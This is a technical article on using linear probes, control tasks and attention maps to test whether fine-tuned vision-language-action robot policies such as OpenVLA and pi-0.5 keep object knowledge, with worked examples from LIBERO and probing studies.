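# Linear probes and attention maps as tests of what fine-tuned robot policies represent

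## Robot policies built from vision-language models, and the two measurements

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the ketchup in the basket", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on large collections of images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. These recordings are scarce compared with web data. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open policy of the same name, reports that even the largest manipulation datasets contain 100,000 to one million examples. Developers therefore hope that the policy will inherit the VLM's knowledge of objects that few robots have handled.

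Researchers have mostly used two tools to examine whether that knowledge survives the further training. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the kind of object in view, from the network's internal activations. An attention map shows which parts of the camera image the network draws on. Both measure what happens inside the network, so relating their results to the robot's behaviour requires separate evidence.

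### From camera image to arm movement

Suppose a ketchup bottle and a milk carton stand on a table in front of a robot running OpenVLA. The policy receives one image of 224 by 224 pixels and one instruction. Two pretrained vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each compute a vector for every square in a 16-by-16 grid over the image. The policy joins the two vectors for each square, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space of the language model's word vectors. This yields 256 patch tokens, one per square. The instruction becomes a sequence of text tokens, and both sequences enter the backbone, the transformer inherited from the VLM. OpenVLA's backbone is Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

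*ROCKET* (2026) reports that the backbone has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer uses attention to update every token's vector with information from other tokens. It computes a set of weights and mixes the other tokens' contents in those proportions. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. The hidden state at the word "ketchup" can therefore carry information about the bottle in the image.

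OpenVLA's attention is causal, so a token cannot draw on the tokens after it. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image patches come before the prompt. The patch tokens therefore receive nothing from the instruction, and for a given image their hidden states are the same whether the user asks for ketchup or milk. Only the later text and action tokens can combine the request with the picture, so those are the tokens to probe for the requested object.

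OpenVLA also outputs its actions as tokens. Each action consists of seven numbers, which describe the change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and assigned the bins to the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model generates an action one token at a time, and the arm carries it out before the next image arrives. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, which accepts several camera views and replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous values.

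The company Physical Intelligence chose a different arrangement for pi-0.5. Its 18-layer backbone comes from the VLM PaliGemma. Image and prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions, so here the hidden states over the milk carton can change with the instruction. A separate network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, generates the movements. It uses flow matching to refine random noise in ten steps into a sequence of 50 future commands. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the action expert attends to the backbone's activations but no backbone token attends to the action expert. NVIDIA's GR00T family also has two parts, a vision-language module followed by a second transformer that generates the motor commands.

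A probe on pi-0.5's backbone tests what information is available to the action expert, which may use very little of it. OpenVLA has no separate action expert, but its hidden states can also contain information that has no effect on the action tokens.

### Three stages of training, and LoRA

Shi and colleagues compare each model at three stages, and most of the research fits their scheme. The pretrained VLM has been trained on images and text but no robot actions. Broad training on robot data turns it into the pretrained VLA, and further training on a particular robot or set of tasks produces the fine-tuned VLA. OpenVLA, for example, began as a VLM called Prismatic-7B and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many laboratories and robots. It can then be fine-tuned on, say, ten tabletop tasks. A claim that "fine-tuning damages the VLM's knowledge" can refer to either training step,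 and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Robot training at both steps is usually by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded action more probable given the image and the instruction. This method, also called behavioural cloning, maximises the average of $\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)$ over the demonstrations, where $a$ is the recorded action, $o$ the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $\pi$ the policy.

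Updating all 7 billion parameters for each new task takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, training only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000 parameters, while $W$ has nearly 17 million. *OpenVLA* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a slightly smaller version of the model. On a set of real-robot tasks, LoRA reached 68.2% success while training 1.4% of the parameters, and full fine-tuning reached 69.7%.

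Training only a few parameters can still change the representations substantially. The OpenVLA team attached LoRA corrections to every linear layer, which allows the hidden states to shift throughout the network. Freezing the vision encoder protects the visual features, but success in the same comparison fell to 47.0% when the encoder was frozen and everything else was trained. Good control seems to require some change in what the policy extracts from the image, and this useful change is hard to distinguish from a loss of knowledge.

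### What the imitation loss leaves unprotected

OpenVLA's training computes its error on the action tokens alone, so the model doesn't have to name the objects it sees. Suppose that in one demonstration the arm reaches for a ketchup bottle, and in another it reaches with the same motion for a milk carton in the same spot. A policy that stopped distinguishing the two objects would have no higher error on this pair.

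*FiberTune* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this point mathematically. It defines an action fiber as the set of all internal representations that lead to the same action. Near a given representation, a small change $\Delta r$ in the averaged visual features changes the policy's output by roughly $J \Delta r$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each feature. If $J \Delta r = 0$, the action, and therefore the loss, stays the same to first order. Changes in colour, object category, background and nearby distractors can all meet this condition.

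The argument shows that the loss does nothing to preserve these features, but not that training erases them, since a feature that does not affect the loss may also stay unchanged. The argument also holds only for small changes. The loss does preserve object knowledge when the action depends on it. If the demonstrations include requests for both ketchup and milk on the same table, a policy that confuses the two will reach for the wrong one and incur an error.

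How often that happens depends on the data. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that operators tend to repeat one task in one fixed scene, so the instruction can be predicted from the image alone. They express the consequence as a bound, $I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$. Given the scene $v$, the information shared by the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If each scene comes with a single instruction, both quantities are zero, and a policy can imitate the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction.

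Developers can add training tasks on which forgetting objects raises the loss. Black and colleagues did this by keeping captioning, question answering and object localisation from the web in both of pi-0.5's own training stages. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to average performance on household tasks, but it made the robot markedly worse at following requests for objects from unfamiliar categories. A policy can evidently lose object knowledge without a detectable drop in ordinary task success. Later fine-tuning on demonstrations alone removes the protection that the web data provides.

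### LIBERO and SimplerEnv

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. It contains 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Research on VLA policies mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. The everyday scene above is close to the Object suite, whose targets include ketchup and milk, with other groceries as distractors.

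Lian and colleagues trained one policy normally on all four suites and another with the instructions hidden. The second policy's success rates show how much of each suite a policy can solve from the picture alone.

| Suite | What distinguishes its tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, given its location | 97.8% | 90.2% |
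| Object | Which grocery item to put in the basket | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Goal | What to do in one shared scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| Long | Multi-step tasks in varied scenes | 92.0% | 86.0% |

This happens because of how the suites pair scenes with tasks. In the Object suite, each target has its own arrangement of distractors (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026), so the layout predicts the task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. The same paper found a similar pattern in an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites, which still succeeded in 100% of Object trials but only 10% of Goal trials when the instructions were unreadable. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that, without any instruction, grasps still cluster around the object the robot handled in training.

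A near-perfect score on the Object suite is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recognise ketchup, even though *OpenVLA* presents the suite as a test of "understanding of object types". The pairing of object and scene also complicates internal measurements, because a classifier meant to detect the target object may succeed by recognising the scene.

SimplerEnv, the other common benchmark, tests policies in simulation after training on recordings of real robots. Lian and colleagues used four of its tasks, including placing a carrot on a plate and stacking one cube on another. The simulated scenes look different from the training images, so memorising scenes helps less. A policy trained without instructions fitted the real recordings almost as well as a normal one, with an action loss of 0.13 against 0.08, but succeeded in close to 0% of SimplerEnv trials. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev,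 Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) built its tests of retained visual knowledge on the same simulator.

### A probe and an attention map on the same table

To apply a linear probe to the ketchup and the milk, a researcher runs the policy on many images with its weights frozen and records the hidden states of the patch tokens that cover each object. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and labels the object "ketchup" or "milk" depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. If the classifier also labels new images correctly, object identity is linearly decodable at that layer. Repeating the procedure on the pretrained VLM and the fine-tuned VLA allows a comparison before and after fine-tuning. Because the classifier also learns from labels, a good score needs controls that separate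 the policy's contribution from the probe's.

An attention map requires no extra training. The researcher chooses a token, such as the word "ketchup" or an action token, and displays its attention weights on the 256 patch tokens at some layer as a grid over the photograph. A bright area on the ketchup bottle means that the chosen token took much of its visual input from there. Kachaev and colleagues compared such maps from OpenVLA's middle layers with those of a VLM. Other researchers score how much the maps overlap with an annotated outline of the object. The weights do not show what information each patch contributed. After several layers, a patch token also carries information from other parts of the image, so a bright area on the bottle need not mean that the network is using the bottle's appearance.

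### Four questions about the ketchup

Disagreements over these results often come from treating four different questions as one.

Object identity is present in the activations if any method, however complicated, could recover from the hidden states which object is the ketchup. This is a weak requirement, since the camera image already contains that information and a network can scramble it without destroying it. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

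A linear probe directly tests whether information is easy to read out linearly. Suppose two internal features have the same sign for ketchup and opposite signs for milk. Together they identify the object perfectly, but no weighted sum of the two can separate the cases. Fine-tuning could produce such an arrangement and lower a probe's score without losing any information.

A linear probe can be perfectly accurate even if the property it detects accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Ketchup scenes and milk scenes may differ along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is enough for a perfect probe, while nearly all the remaining variation reflects the layout of the table. Testing whether a property organises the activations requires methods that compare whole sets of them, such as clustering or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets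 of activations arrange the same inputs.

To test whether information in the model determines the action, a researcher can change the request or alter the hidden states directly, then observe the arm. For example, the researcher might ask for milk in a scene where the training data always asked for ketchup. If the robot's choice changes with the request, information about the request must have reached the action through some activations, though not necessarily the ones the researcher probed.

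The answers can differ within a single policy. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, then requested a different object in a familiar scene. Linear probes on the instruction tokens recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. But the activations had become organised more by scene than by object, and in most trials the robot still went for the object named in the original instruction.

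## How a linear probe works and what its accuracy can mean

A near-perfect probe score, like those from pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, depends on both the policy and how the researcher built and tested the probe. The researcher chooses the layer, the tokens, how to combine their hidden states, the classifier and the test examples, and each choice changes what the score means.

### Fitting the classifier

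Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented probes as a general tool for studying deep networks. They recorded the features $h_k$ at layer $k$ of an image classifier and trained a separate classifier on them:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ produce one score per category, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network frozen. Fitting them is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

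The same method works for numerical properties. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used it to monitor pi-0.5 for task failures. They ran 300 successful demonstrations through the policy, averaged the hidden states over all tokens at a given layer to get a vector $z$, and fitted $w^\top z + b$ to the fraction of the demonstration remaining. While the robot is working, the monitor reports a failure if the robot's estimated progress falls behind the usual schedule.

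A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than that. They therefore add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. With two categories, labelled $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, ridge logistic regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a numerical target, such as an object's position, ridge regression uses the squared error $(y_i - w^\top x_i - b)^2$ in place of the logarithm.

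*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of the procedure. The researchers rescale every dimension using the mean and standard deviation of the training examples alone, try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that does best on a validation set. They then refit the probe and report its accuracy on a separate test set. Across six language models and six datasets, tuning $\lambda$ raised the average accuracy over layers by 3.5 percentage points compared with a preset penalty. A gap of that size in probe accuracy between a pretrained and a fine-tuned policy could therefore come from the penalty alone, unless the researcher tunes $\lambda$ separately for each policy.

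### Which tokens the probe reads

A researcher can probe for information about the ketchup bottle itself by averaging the hidden states of the patch tokens that cover it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used this method to test whether VLMs represent which of two objects is closer to the camera. It averaged the tokens inside each object's outline and trained a linear probe on the contrast between the two averages. The probe was highly accurate, but it might have relied on where the objects were in the frame, or on an expectation that cups stand in front of sofas. The researchers therefore swapped the image but kept the question, the token positions and the probe the same. Accuracy fell sharply, so position alone could not explain the result. The probe also worked for combinations of object categories missing from its training data.

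Averaging over the whole image suits properties of the whole scene, such as the progress of a task, more than individual small objects. If the bottle covers four of OpenVLA's 256 patches, it contributes less than 2% of the average, and the table may be easier for the probe to detect.

Probe results from text tokens call for more caution. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that in VLMs, the tokens of a query such as "describe the image" store global information about the picture. A probe on the instruction tokens can therefore recover information that came only from the camera. It can also recover the word "ketchup" because the user typed it. In that case, high accuracy on the named object shows that the layer still encodes which word was typed, but not that the policy connected the word to the bottle.

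What a probe's accuracy means also depends on the property it predicts. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, observe that existing probes of VLA policies predict static quantities, such as an object's current position. A robot also needs to anticipate the effects of its movements. Jeong and colleagues therefore define a probe whose weights depend on a candidate sequence of actions and which predicts the quantity's later value, such as an object's height after a lift. This probe could fail on a policy even if static probes succeed.

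### Holding out frames, scenes or tasks

Robot recordings consist of long runs of nearly identical frames. If a researcher assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, almost every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, so a probe can succeed by recognising the recording. Holding out whole recordings prevents this, but the test set may still contain the same table layouts, which are enough to identify the target in LIBERO's Object suite. To test whether a probe detects the object rather than the scene, the test set must pair familiar objects with layouts that were paired with other targets in training.

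Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter. They compared several failure detectors on six simulated tasks, then trained them on three of the tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible divisions. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector measures how unusual pi-0.5's activations look, and its score fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on unseen tasks. The score of a small neural network trained on the same activations, with runs labelled as successes or failures, fell only from 0.930 to 0.896. Neither detector is a linear probe, but the comparison shows that a readout can fail on new tasks even when the activations contain information that transfers.

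### Any labelling can fit

A probe can achieve perfect accuracy on its training examples even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose there are $N$ hidden states with $d$ dimensions each, and a researcher gives each one a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. A perfect probe exists if the equations

$$w^\top x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

have a solution. There are $N$ equations and $d+1$ unknowns. Once $d$ reaches $N-1$, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and a solution exists for every possible labelling. The only condition is that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Cover proved a stronger statement, that a linear function can then put the points in any order.

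With more points, some labellings become impossible. Cover and Efron give the exact number that a boundary through the origin can achieve. For a probe with $D = d+1$ adjustable numbers, including the offset $b$, it is

$$C(N,D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

out of $2^N$. The proportion is exactly one half when $N = 2D$. For OpenVLA's 4,096-dimensional hidden states, this means that a linear probe could fit every labelling of 4,097 points in general position and half of all labellings of 8,194. A LIBERO suite has only 500 demonstrations. With one averaged vector from each, a perfect fit is possible whatever the labels.

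Real hidden states need not be in general position, but Gao and colleagues report that labelled ones are often nearly separable. Without a penalty on their size, the probe's weights can then grow without limit while the training loss approaches zero. Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorisation if they differ enough from the training examples. If the frames of each demonstration form a tight cluster, a probe can learn an arbitrary label for each of the 500 clusters and reproduce it on held-out frames from the same demonstrations.

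High dimensionality can also make a probe miss information that is present. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies whether language models represent options before choosing one, trained its main probe on 2,625 examples in 5,376 dimensions. In a follow-up, one control score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. A comparison between training stages therefore needs the same number of examples at each stage and, ideally, a plot of score against training-set size to show whether the scores have levelled off.

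### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who study language models met this problem in the late 2010s, when many kinds of probes were reaching high accuracy on grammar tasks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much the probe could learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, used that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same type of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

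A linear probe on hidden states from the language model ELMo tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and a small neural network tagged 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The linear probe's selectivity was therefore 26.0 points and the network's only 4.5, although their tagging accuracies were almost equal. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

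In an example with invented numbers, a researcher has many images of 40 grocery items, half of them drinks, and trains probes to tell drinks from other items. For the control task, the researcher labels each item by coin toss and uses the same label in every image of it. The test images are new but show the same 40 items.

| Model and probe (invented numbers) | Drink or not | Random labels | Selectivity |
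|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VLM, linear probe | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Fine-tuned VLA, linear probe | 91% | 63% | 28 points |
| Fine-tuned VLA, small neural network | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by four points on the real labels and by 12 points on the control labels. One explanation for the difference is that individual items became harder to tell apart, while most of the distinction between drinks and other items remained. The four-point drop alone would show only that drinks became slightly harder to recognise. The neural network recovers the lost accuracy, but it is almost as accurate on labels assigned by coin toss, so its 96% is weak evidence about the policy.

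This control only works if the same items appear in training and testing. A probe can't predict a randomly assigned label for an item it has never seen, so its control score on new items drops to chance. Testing on new items already guards against memorisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did, and researchers have adapted their control to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when patched into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore trained two sets of control probes. One used a random label for each position, and the other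 used the real labels shuffled among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

A robotics researcher could shuffle object labels within each scene in the same way. If every scene has only one target, as in LIBERO's Object suite, the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is zero. This would correctly show that the data cannot distinguish knowledge of the object from knowledge of the scene.

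A high score on a control task can reflect a clear representation of individual items instead of an overly powerful probe. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the hidden state may represent very clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48% on a random-label task and argued that using random labels does not guarantee that only the probe can learn them.

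A network with random weights provides another baseline. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained handwritten-digit network and found that the error fell from 8% to 2% through its random layers. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), probes on small networks were perfectly accurate on synthetic data before and throughout training. In such cases the score gives no evidence that training taught the network the property. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes several baselines, including the most common label, simpler features and random networks, but recommends no single one. Researchers can also train a dedicated model for the property to estimate the highest achievable score.

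### Information and ease of reading

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without any compression. Both train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and batches that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total cost is

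$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{n=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_n \mid x_n)}$$

where $q_j(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_{j-1}$ examples gives to the correct label of example $n$. If the hidden states make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the total is small. For ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones, but sending the labels took 96 kilobits for the real task and 515 for the random one. The cost separates the two tasks much more clearly than accuracy does.

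Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If the purpose of a probe is to measure how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, the relevant quantity is the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Any probe gives only a lower bound on it, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no reason to prefer linear probes, and researchers should use the best probe they can train.

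The same argument makes the measurement less interesting. The language model BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, no information is lost. The same holds for a robot policy, which can scramble the camera image's information about the ketchup without destroying it.

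The objection refutes the claim that a probe measures the amount of information, but it doesn't settle whether a property is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease. Linear probing offers a narrow one, in which a property is easy to extract if a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can recover it. This definition is reasonable for a transformer because its layers begin by applying linear maps to the hidden states, but later layers can also perform nonlinear computations that the probe cannot.

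### Rises and falls across layers

The principle behind this argument is the data-processing inequality. If $X$ determines $Y$ and $Y$ determines $Z$, as with an image and two successive layers, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes usually become more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error in predicting the ImageNet category fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, so the improvement means the category became easier to extract with a linear probe.

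In a transformer, the inequality applies to all the tokens in a layer together. A single token can gain information when attention moves it from other tokens. If object identity becomes harder to read at the patches and easier to read at the instruction tokens, the network may have moved it.

A fall in probe accuracy can mean that the network discarded the information, moved it to tokens the probe isn't given, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. If a nonlinear probe recovers the property and passes its own controls, that would rule out complete loss. If the nonlinear probe also fails, the information is more likely to have been lost, but a better probe or more data might still recover it.

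Probe accuracy also commonly falls in the late layers of VLMs that have never controlled a robot. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the image tokens support segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Performance rose gradually over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. This may be because the last layers prepare the next word, which does not require a detailed map of the image. A drop near the end of a fine-tuned policy is therefore not evidence of damage from robot training.

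It is fairer to compare the same layer before and after training, fitting a new probe each time with the same images, tokens and labels. Applying the old probe to the new model tests whether the property still lies along the same direction, and it could fail even if a new probe would be as accurate as the old one was before training. Plotting accuracy across all layers is better than testing a single layer, because training may change which layer the property is easiest to read from.

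### Testing whether the model uses the property

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so the probe's success shows that the hidden states correlate with a property, but not that the model's output depends on that property. Belinkov's review identifies this as a main limitation of probing, which no choice of probe or control removes. The review describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property.

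In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected the hidden states to remove the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated the process until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. Removing any set of directions may worsen these predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

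A probe recovered basic parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy. Removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe also recovered the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common label. But removing this information left word-prediction accuracy essentially unchanged, at 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy.

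The method removes only what linear classifiers can detect, and it can also remove correlated properties. Even if removing a property at one layer does not hurt performance, the model may have used that property at an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain the result for phrase beginnings. Researchers have since done similar removals in robot policies.

### Visual features that models fail to use

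Computer vision researchers have long used linear probes for a different purpose, to compare image encoders. They freeze each encoder and train a linear classifier on its features to recognise the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy indicates how useful the features would be for training a new classifier. Researchers have applied a 100-category version of this test to OpenVLA. A robot policy contains no such classifier, so a good score shows only that one could be trained on its features.

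Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in VLMs in *Hidden in plain sight*. They connected each of four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, through a trained projector. The encoders stayed frozen, so each VLM received exactly the features that the researchers could test directly. The six tasks depended on vision and required little outside knowledge. In low-level matching, for example, the model must choose which of four dots in one photograph marks the same point as a dot in another photograph with different lighting or a different viewpoint.

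To test the encoder directly on this task, Fu and colleagues compared its features at the marked points and chose the most similar pair. They gave the VLM the same problem as a multiple-choice question, and also gave it the question with a blank image to see how it answered without visual evidence. These are the accuracies for the encoder DINOv2.

| Task | Direct test of features | VLM | VLM with blank image |
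|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On low-level matching, the VLM scored below the 25% expected from guessing, although a simple comparison of its input features solved more than 80% of the problems. The ranking of encoders also changed: DINOv2 was best on five of the six tasks in the direct test, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any.

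Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models failed. On four of the tasks, they repeated the direct test on the image tokens inside the projector and the language model. The features remained useful through most of the network, with some sharp drops in the final layer. Adding trainable tokens to the prompt helped only a little. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks, which suggests that the main problem was how it used the features.

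Except in the depth test, memorisation by a probe can't explain this gap, because the direct tests compare features without training a classifier. But the direct tests have an advantage, because the researchers specify which points to compare and how, while the VLM must find the dots, match them across images and answer with a letter. Fine-tuning may have improved the language model's handling of this format as well as its use of the features.

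*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in counting by following individual mistakes through the layers. It used images in which the correct number differs from the familiar one, and trained a small neural network to read the count at each layer. When a Qwen model gave the familiar but wrong answer, an accurate probe at some middle layer had assigned more than half the probability to the correct count in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Later layers then favoured the familiar number. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise conclude that VLMs encode reliable visual evidence that they under-use. Highlighting the relevant image regions improved accuracy without further training.

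The language model sometimes makes good use of what the encoder provides. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues examined three VLMs whose CLIP-family encoders have known weaknesses, and found that the visual features still contain semantic information the language model can readily use. A VLM may therefore be good at naming the ketchup but poor at matching exact points on the bottle, and a robot needs to do both. Since a VLA policy starts from such a model, a gap between what a probe recovers and what the robot does may have existed before robot training. To attribute the gap to fine-tuning, researchers need to test the pretrained VLM's answers as well as its activations.

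## Probing policies before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could weaken a policy's knowledge of objects because, to first order, the action loss does not penalise changes in the hidden state that leave the action the same. Lin and colleagues based their training method, FiberTune, on this argument. A small change $u$ in $r$, the average hidden state of the patch tokens, does not affect the loss to first order if $Ju = 0$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to $r$. With seven output numbers and 4,096 features, $J$ has seven rows, so the directions with $Ju = 0$ span at least 4,089 of the 4,096 dimensions. If the arm always reaches for whatever stands in one spot, the direction that separates ketchup from milk can be one of these.

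$J$ differs between examples, so a direction that has no effect on the action in one scene may determine it in another. The loss therefore gives a feature some protection if it affects the action anywhere in the data. A feature that never affects the action has no such protection, but something must still cause it to fade. One possible cause is that all scenes share the weights that training adjusts. An update that improves the reach in one scene also shifts the hidden states in others, and if that shift makes ketchup and milk harder to distinguish without changing the action, the loss does not reverse it.

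Lin and colleagues looked for this kind of fading in pi-0.5. Calculating $J$ throughout training would take too much compute, so they fitted a linear probe that predicts the robot's action from $r$, removed the directions the probe uses, and examined what remained. The probe is a rough substitute for $J$. When they compared the two on one benchmark, about half of the probe's energy lay in the seven directions to which the action was most sensitive.

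They summarised the remainder by its effective rank,

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If $k$ directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is $k$. On 64 fixed scenes from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with coloured blocks, a drawer, a slider and lights, it fell from 11.35 to 4.24 during ordinary fine-tuning. The remainder's CKA with the features of a general-purpose image encoder fell from 0.255 to 0.112. The visual features therefore became less varied, as the argument predicts, although this was a weak policy that completed on average only 0.8 of the five tasks in a sequence.

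A lower effective rank does not mean that a probe can recover less. In another CALVIN test, Lin and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict the states of the drawer, slider and lights, then tested it on scenes with unfamiliar block colours. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with FiberTune, which adds training terms that encourage similarity to the image encoder and a wide spread of variance. The comparison has no score from before fine-tuning, so the ten-point gap measures the benefit of the added terms, not how much information ordinary fine-tuning removed.

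### ImageNet categories in OpenVLA

Kachaev and colleagues tested how well a linear probe could read object categories from OpenVLA's visual features. They fine-tuned the pretrained model with LoRA on 1,400 simulated pick-and-place demonstrations with 16 objects and 16 tables. They then froze the model, averaged its visual tokens into one vector per photograph and trained a linear classifier on 100 ImageNet categories. They also tested a version fine-tuned with an extra alignment loss, which pulls the policy's visual features towards those of a teacher, the strong image encoder C-RADIOv3.

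| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, pretrained | 79.88% |
| OpenVLA, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.48% |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuning with alignment loss | 82.13% |
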